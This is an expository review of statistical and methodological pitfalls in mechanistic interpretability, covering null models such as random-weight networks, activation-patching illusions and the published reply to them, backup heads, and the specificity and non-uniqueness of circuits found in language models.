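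The baselines also learn more than their names suggest. A label describes when a feature activates, which depends on the encoder, and both frozen-decoder versions have a trained encoder. The version with a random encoder is a stricter null model for labels, and it did badly. The soft-frozen directions can also move, and a turn of 37 degrees is enough to take a direction from a right angle with a true feature to a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 is perfect alignment. However, when the team allowed a turn of only 18 degrees, one-feature probing fell only to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68. These measures are evidently not very sensitive to whether the directions are right, but that doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs".

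The baselines are most useful for interpreting scores. The causal-editing score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, a trained JumpReLU autoencoder scored 0.53, while one frozen version scored 0.49 despite having zero explained variance and chance-level probing performance. Without this comparison, a researcher might have taken 0.53 for partial success.

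### A dead salmon and a random BERT

Neuroscientists also have a famous null model. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They divided the scanned volume into 8,064 voxels (small blocks) and tested whether each voxel's signal differed between photographs and rest. Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

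With 8,064 independent tests at that threshold, about eight false positives would be expected, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴ ≈ 99.97%

Signals in neighbouring voxels are correlated, so the calculation is only approximate, and false positives tend to form clusters that look like real activity. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a much looser threshold. Every major analysis package already included such corrections, but many researchers left them out. In a later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 fMRI studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had used a correction, compared with 9 of 42 at a conference poster session.

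*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which Méloux and colleagues posted in December 2025 and have since revised, uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Their example is a BERT model with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and checked whether the averages correlated with positive reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance.

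Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon, but not a probe's success. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, whereas the activations of a BERT with random weights do contain information about the reviews, because they depend on which words are present. The probe's accuracy is real, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to something BERT had learned.

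### Testing against random copies

Méloux and colleagues propose asking whether a result beats the same analysis on random networks, instead of whether it beats guessing. The researcher makes B random copies of the network, repeats the whole analysis on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

The trained network counts as one of B + 1 networks. If training made no difference, it would be equally likely to have any rank among them.

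Suppose a probe on a trained network is 78% accurate, and the best result from 20 copies with random weights is 74%. Then p = 1/21, or 0.048, the smallest value possible with 20 copies. If one copy had reached 78%, p would be 2/21, or 0.095, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or 0.0099, and p stays below 0.05 even if four copies match the trained network.

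Testing many things makes false positives more likely, as in the salmon study. For 12 layers, the simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, giving 0.0042. A p-value from 100 copies cannot be that small, so the researcher would need at least 239. Testing 16,000 autoencoder features one at a time would take about 320,000 copies. This form of the test is therefore more practical for a summary score, or for a few features chosen in advance, than for a whole dictionary.

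Méloux and colleagues compared a trained BERT with 100 random-weight copies on each of three probing tasks. On sentiment, every layer of the trained model did better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers came closer to being so. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

The third task used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the final layers of the trained network did clearly better than that. Here training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The p-value does not measure how much training added, so a researcher should report the difference as well.

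Researchers can use other null models to test different things. Randomising the layers but keeping the embeddings, as in the geography task, tests what the layers contribute. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have fitted arbitrary labels, and a partly trained copy can show when during training a structure appeared. Some of these tests need very little compute even for large models, because they reuse activations the researcher has already collected.

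### Circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues had already applied hypothesis tests to circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Most of their comparisons were with randomly chosen parts of the same trained network. They took six published circuits and subjected them to three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit alone and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a given input.
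- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's performance bears no relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no unnecessary connections.

To set a standard for "unnecessary" in the minimality test, the team added a random path to the circuit, assumed the path was useless, and measured how much the score changed when they removed one of its connections. A connection in the original circuit fails the test if removing it changes the score by no more than that.

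| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into networks by design | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (variable names in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (the Mary and John sentence) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (a war's end year follows its start) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

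The four circuits discovered by researchers were still far from arbitrary. The Mary and John circuit and the greater-than circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary and John circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit without making either less faithful.

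Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that the test did not detect a problem. With too little data, a poor circuit would also pass, and the team did not measure how often that happens.

They also ablated parts of the model by substituting activations from an altered sentence. For the Mary and John and greater-than circuits, ablating the entire model this way did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. The anomaly disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. The damage done by removing a circuit is therefore not enough to establish that the circuit is right.

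### What null models leave open

Méloux and colleagues divide interpretability failures into four kinds:

- **Estimation error:** the result changes with the sample or the random seed, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
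- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a researcher cites a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment.

Standard statistics can deal with the first, and null models with much of the last. Neither solves non-identifiability, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deepest problem. They illustrate it with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Ablating either unit leaves the output correct, so the other looks like the complete circuit. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size.

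Other interventions can distinguish between the circuits. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, which the circuit containing only B fails to predict. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving only the circuit with both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will do this.

The paper therefore asks researchers to state what behaviour they are explaining and on which inputs, which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. It also asks them to report how much error remains, how the result varies with seeds, data and analysis choices, and how it compares with a suitable null model. If several explanations fit the evidence, they should report all of them. They should also say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

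Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. They also concede that a researcher could follow every step and still choose the questions, or the list of permitted explanations, so that a preferred explanation ranks first. Reporting those choices lets readers see that the list was short and treat it as an assumption.

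## A patching experiment that can point to the wrong place

Labels and probes can't show whether a network uses the information it contains. Researchers expected activation patching to settle that question. If changing one part of the activations makes the answer change to match, that part must affect the answer. Patching also looks safer than setting activations to zero, because the replacement values come from a real run of the same network.

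Early circuit studies mostly patched whole components, such as attention heads. But features are usually directions in activation space, so researchers began to patch one direction at a time and leave the rest of the activations alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the network's answer in the intended way through a pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

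### The illusion in three units

To patch from input A into input B, the researcher measures how far each input's activations extend along the chosen direction v, which has length 1. These measurements are p_A and p_B. The patch then corrects B's activations h_B by the difference:

patched activations = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

Everything at right angles to v stays as it was in B.

As a simple example, a network turns a number x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and outputs the sum of the second and third. It always returns x, and only the third unit carries x to the output. The table shows the results of patching activations from a run on −1 into a run on 1.

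| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First unit, (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second together, (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | 0 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) replaces the average of the first two units but keeps the difference between them. The average goes from 0.5 to −0.5 and the difference stays at 1, so the units become 0 and −1. The second unit is 0 for every input, but the patch sets it to −1 and changes the output from 1 to 0. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that (1, 1, 0) carries some of x.

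The first unit is a disconnected direction, because it varies with x but cannot affect the output. The second is a dormant direction, because it could affect the output but never varies. Patching along their sum transfers part of the disconnected direction's variation to the dormant one. In Makelov and colleagues' version, the second unit counts double in the output, so this patch gives −1, the same result as patching the third unit. The values all come from real runs, but no input produces the combination (0, −1, 1).

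### The illusion in GPT-2

Real networks have many disconnected directions. In each MLP of GPT-2 Small, 3,072 hidden units feed into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions, three-quarters of the total, cannot affect anything later in the network.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues worked out how this model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to choose the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups but did not seem to contribute. Makelov and colleagues searched it anyway with distributed alignment search (DAS), which repeatedly adjusts a direction until patching it produces the desired answers. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names at the start, so a successful patch would make the model favour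 "John", the wrong name.

They tested the directions on names and sentence templates that the search had not used. In the table, a 100% reduction in the preference for the right name means there is no average preference for either name, and a larger reduction means the average preference is for the wrong name. The residual stream is the running total that every layer adds to.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
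|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. The team also ran the search on a null model, an MLP with random weights, and found a direction with an even larger effect. The illusion therefore seems to depend more on the MLP's position in the network than on what it has learned.

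Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall, using the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole MLP. This may explain Hase and colleagues' earlier finding that ROME, which changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights, works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit does almost the same thing as an intervention along a single direction that relies heavily on a disconnected part, so a successful edit isn't evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

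Their main check, shown in the table, is to remove the disconnected part and see whether the effect survives. They also compare how strongly the two kinds of sentence differ along each part, and they recommend searching in the residual stream, because information passing between layers at the same position cannot bypass it. They look for evidence beyond the final answer as well. For the residual-stream direction, they confirmed that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it, and that it closely matches the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78).

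### The reply

The developers of DAS, a group centred on Stanford, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept the mathematics and agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common. They also praise the original paper for making researchers think harder about the geometry. But they reject the word "illusion" and think the evidence from real models is weak.

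Their main argument is that overlap with disconnected directions is normal. A network's activations vary in certain directions across inputs, and nothing in training prevents those directions from overlapping with ones that don't affect later layers. A feature spread over many units will therefore usually have a disconnected part, even if the network uses the feature.

Wu and colleagues apply the main check to the version of the toy network where the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Lowering the second unit by 1 and raising the third by 2 leaves this output unchanged, so (0, −1, 2) is a disconnected direction too. The third unit, which everyone regards as genuine, overlaps with this direction. Removing the overlap leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this remainder has only 20% of the original effect. When they patch from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the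 check wrongly rejects the third unit.

This counterexample depends on a choice of scale. Wu and colleagues don't rescale the shortened remainder to length 1, and say that doing so would make the problem worse. In fact, a patch along the rescaled remainder recovers the genuine direction's full effect, but it also recovers the illusory direction's. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one does. The check therefore can't separate the two in a network with a single output. This need not happen in an MLP with 768 outputs, so the toy example is a reason to interpret the check cautiously rather than abandon it.

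Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments:

- **Name position:** the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, whereas they routinely get much higher figures, such as about 85% in a study of another model. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything.
- **The measure of preference:** a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half the preference without changing any answer.
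- **Activation patterns:** a difference in how strongly two kinds of sentence activate a direction is only a correlation, so it cannot support a causal claim.
- **Factual recall:** the search used a single pair of facts for each direction and tested on the same pair. It could have succeeded by learning to return one fixed answer.

The last objection is the most damaging, because the factual-recall directions were never tested on new facts. The example about probabilities fits the name experiment less well. GPT-2 Small preferred the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. The team measured this preference on a logarithmic scale, so removing 46.7% of it still leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads share the job of signalling name position, so they would not expect one component alone to flip many answers.

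The two groups nearly agree about the MLP. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers and patching the MLP flipped 4%. They inferred from the low score that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Makelov and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the direction's reliance on a disconnected part. Checking for a low score would miss an illusory direction that happened to work well.

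### What turns on the word "illusion"

The toy network has another possible description. If the researcher takes (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) as the basic units in place of the first two, the double-weighted version computes

x − x + x = x

The first term comes from the supposedly illusory direction, which now carries x to the output, while the second term cancels it. The patch changes only the first term. Both descriptions give the same output for every input, so we can't choose between them by watching the network run normally. Wu and colleagues therefore interpret the patching result as a discovery about the network's causal structure, while Makelov and colleagues consider it a mistake.

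Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative and admit that they have no general definition of the true explanation. They still think cancellation is unlikely in real models. Their reasoning implies that nearly every seemingly idle MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair of directions, even with random weights, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs were involved. They also assume that heads and MLPs are meaningful units, which rules out descriptions that mix them freely.

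The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Patching the direction does change the answer, so someone who wants to know how the model will respond to interventions should count the direction as real. But the patch is not sufficient evidence of how the model answers ordinary prompts.

The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), added a co-author, Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the reply. It attributes the effect to "naïve approaches" to patching directions and says it seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. It keeps the word "illusion" and the argument that the problem should be common.

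### How often does it happen?

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the wider problem in terms of hidden pathways, which are parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active and change behaviour under an intervention. Unnatural activations can also be harmless, so a researcher needs a way to tell which interventions depended on a hidden pathway.

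Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, and the team could switch them off to see whether a successful patch had needed them. One kind of planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. With that kind, on a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successful patches relied mainly on the planted pathways. DAS found them without being told to, because it optimised for the right output and they were an easy way to produce it. A successful patch found by such a search is therefore weaker evidence than one along a direction chosen beforehand.

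On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far patched activations are from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying the successes that used a planted pathway. Liu and Chen got better results by forcing later units to stay within the range they normally have when the model gives the same answer, then measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well unless every unit in the pathway stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

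They then applied the downstream test to the original models, without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where the team had barred the search from using the genuine direction for singular and plural subjects. These figures don't settle the original dispute, because the test misses some pathways and all the patches were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions. How often illusions occur inside MLPs remains uncertain.

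### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS normally looks for straight directions. Some features may have a more complicated shape, so a researcher might want to allow curved ones too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the search includes them.

The researcher starts with an algorithm the network might be using. For the Mary and John task, the algorithm first checks whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to", then chooses the remaining name. An alignment map translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. The researcher swaps the value of the pattern variable between two sentences, translates the result back into activations, and checks whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention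 accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. Under these assumptions, each input produces distinct activations. A sufficiently complicated map can use them to identify the input and then supply whatever activations make the remaining layers produce the required answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

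Their experiments also covered networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights 100% of the time. It matched a small randomly weighted network for comparing pairs of inputs over 80% of the time. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely, but they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

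In practice, the maps could not fit everything. One of the three algorithms for the small network stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were still too simple. In the Mary and John task, a map trained on one set of names did badly on a completely different set, which suggests that it had memorised names. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, as is running the same search on a random network. Neither test shows how complicated a map should be, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide. A high score is therefore meaningful only if the researcher also reports the limits on the map.

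### When an ablation does nothing

Patching can make an idle part look important, and ablation can hide a part's importance if other parts compensate for its loss. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in the Mary and John circuit, which contribute more when someone ablates the heads that normally copy the name. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual questions.

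They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. The total effect should normally be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs normally reduce the score of the preferred answer, and they reduced it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

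Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they found backups in a model trained without dropout. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies the effect as overdetermination, where several pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour, and recommends more targeted interventions.

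The excuse that later heads compensated for an ablation is therefore sometimes correct. Suppose a proposed circuit includes head A, but ablating A lowers the model's preference for "Mary" by only 0.1. Either A doesn't matter or another head, B, compensates for its loss. Ablating both can separate these possibilities:

| What the researcher ablates | Fall in preference if A is irrelevant | Fall if B compensates for A |
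|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B alone | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A and B | about 0.3 | 2.0 |

The numbers are invented, but the large joint effect in the last column is what we would expect if A and B were redundant. The researcher can also ablate A while holding B at its value from the normal run, so that B cannot compensate. Either way, the researcher must measure A's contribution in the normal run, because the same joint effect would appear if B normally performed the task and A were the backup. For a head that acts mainly through later heads, this means measuring what it contributes to them, since its direct effect on the answer may be close to zero.

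GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a researcher who tries partners for A until one produces a large drop may simply have found a damaging pair. The excuse becomes testable if the researcher names B and the expected drop in advance, and also ablates B with a few unrelated heads for comparison. If the predicted drop doesn't appear, the original failed ablation should count against the circuit.

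## Circuits that turn out to serve every task

In circuit papers, researchers usually claim to have found the circuit for a particular task, such as adding two numbers. To show that the circuit is necessary, they ablate it and check that the model can no longer do the task. To show that it is sufficient, they ablate everything else and check that the circuit can do the task alone. Shi and colleagues built on these ideas to test published circuits.

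A circuit can pass both tests without being specific to the task. Removing a car's battery stops the radio, but it also stops the headlights, so the battery isn't specific to the radio. The tests also don't show whether the model uses the same parts on every example, or whether a different set of parts would have passed just as well.

### Swapping circuits between tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how much ablating one task's circuit harms performance on other tasks. It used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary and John task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. The five models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters.

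Patching every component separately would take too long, so they used two methods that estimate all the effects at once. EAP-IG takes the change in a component's activation between an original and an altered prompt and multiplies it by a gradient, which measures how quickly the right answer's score changes with that activation. RelP does the same with a modified gradient. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the top-scoring 10% of components formed that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit contained the components found in at least half of the prompt circuits. "Reuse" is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

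Any large ablation does some harm, so they compared each circuit with a random set from outside it, intended to have the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy after ablating the random set − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / normal accuracy

They then compared the circuit with those of the other five tasks:

specificity gap for task A = accuracy lost on A by ablating A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A by ablating each other task's circuit

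Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 69 points on average. The gap is one point, so the addition circuit has almost no special connection with addition.

They ran everything twice, once with whole heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with single MLP neurons.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
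|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components recurred from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task but hardly recurred. The pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons.

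A researcher who ran only the necessity test with EAP-IG would have reported an addition circuit, and, with the science questions, a science circuit containing many of the same parts. Ablating a circuit and testing the model on that circuit's own task is a positive test in Klayman and Ha's sense. Accuracy should collapse whether the circuit is specific to addition or the model needs those parts for everything, so the collapse can't distinguish between the two.

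The choice of method also affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

MLP blocks explain much of this. EAP-IG's addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains only MLP blocks, 24 of the model's 26. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so their overlap must be 0.85 or more. Ablating nearly every MLP block would probably ruin performance on any task, so the specificity gap is likely to be small. A circuit this large also spoils the random control, because only two MLP blocks remain outside it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks. The necessity scores for EAP-IG's component circuits are therefore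 probably too high.

A better test of whether a circuit contains anything specific to its task is to set aside the parts it shares with other circuits. When Li and Subramani did this, the components unique to the addition circuit mattered mostly for addition. Ablating them removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five circuits, ablating the unique components hurt other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. The addition researcher would therefore have been partly right, but would have needed this comparison to know which part was right.

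In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to digits in addition problems and to names in the Mary and John task. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their heads, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. The heavy overlap between the circuits for addition and science questions makes that inference less safe.

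Averaging over prompts can also discard the components that determine the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the 256 autoencoder features that recurred across Mary and John prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

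### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Even a specific and consistent circuit might not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

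The team found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might run. Both algorithms had mappings that passed every intervention test, 159 in total.

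The larger total includes some near-duplicates, because subnetworks that differ by one connection count separately. The success of both algorithms is more troubling, since their intermediate steps differ.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had the same problem, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

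Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest that, as in the dispute over patching, this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

### Running the search again

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search and check whether it finds the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using EAP-IG and related methods on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They tested the models on the Mary and John task, subject–verb agreement and the greater-than task.

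They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, so each new dataset omitted about 37% of the original examples. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. Overlap was higher with freshly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799).

Changing the settings could have a larger effect. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the team changed how they combined scores across prompts and what they used to replace activations. The new circuit and the reference circuit shared 3 of 35 connections (an overlap of 0.086). On the Mary and John task, two ways of estimating the scores produced circuits that shared 1 of 14 connections (0.071).

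The Mary and John result is weaker evidence than it looks because the circuits compared were all tiny, with 3 to 12 connections, and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. They would have failed a sufficiency test, so their disagreement with one another reveals little about circuits that pass. The two greater-than circuits matched the model on about 80% of prompts, so their difference is harder to dismiss.

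The instability arises partly because a connection's importance varies between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With a fast approximation, it often exceeded the average. They recommend reporting how much circuits overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable. More data might reduce this kind of instability, but it would not help anyone choose among the 85 perfect XOR circuits.

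### Looking for a different circuit on purpose

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 Small for alternative circuits for the same task. Each circuit had to do the task with every connection outside it set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

For the Mary and John task, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that both chose the right name every time. The two shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Pairs for other tasks had overlaps of 5% to 11%. The paper calls such overlaps close to chance, but with about 32,500 connections in the model, two random sets of these sizes would share about

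1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46

The circuits therefore shared about twice as many connections as chance would predict, though still very few.

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect alternatives. If four connections raise the right answer's score by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, keeping the first and last adds 5 points, and so does keeping the middle two. A model with thousands of connections has many more such combinations, and a circuit only has to put the right name ahead. A stricter requirement apparently leaves fewer alternatives. When the team used another search method and required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every word, the lowest overlap between circuits rose from 0.064 to 0.340.

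They believe that such circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads. Their results make this doubtful. Removing the 1,158-connection circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, roughly chance, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. If that other circuit were an independent route to the answer, the model should have stayed accurate. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the other circuit.

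Twenty searches gave a similar result. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. The paper treats this small fraction as evidence against a common core, but adding circuits can never raise the fraction. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost never all share even one connection. A circuit of only those 11 connections also gave the right name more than 90% of the time.

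From these 11, the team extracted a chain of three that scored 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

The chain may not reflect how the model normally chooses the name. Wang and colleagues had found that this head usually lowers the score of a name it attends to. The chain gives the head no information about where to attend, so the head presumably attends to all words about equally and suppresses "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary". The circuit would then in effect be counting names, but it would still pass a sufficiency test.

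Removing all three connections from the team's existing circuits cut their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the team excluded the three connections from a new search, it found no circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task. It could still find good circuits for each order of the names separately, and concluded that the chain was not essential. But within one order, the right answer is always in the same position, first or second, so a circuit could succeed at the easier task of copying the name from that position.

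### Different circuits, similar behaviour

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that look different behave differently. Their main task was copying, in which the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with D. They kept the task the same and varied how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models using ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that make little difference. The circuits covered four frequency bands and a mixed set, with three samples of each per model.

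Circuits for rare and common words differed, and in the four larger models those for rare words were bigger. However, when the search was repeated with new samples in the largest model, circuits for the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for different bands. This weakens the evidence that the model copies rare words by a separate mechanism. A researcher who tested each circuit only on its own words might have reported such a mechanism, because they would have found each circuit necessary and largely sufficient.

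The team then took the connections unique to one word set and added them to the core common to all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that word set and 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. Across the five models, between 81% and 97% of the benefit transferred. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

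To check that this test could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on two tasks, copying from the prompt and answering from a memorised table. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated which task to do. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two tasks. In those six, connections unique to one task gave no benefit on the other. These models serve as a positive control, the counterpart of a null model, because they are known to contain the difference that the test is meant to detect.

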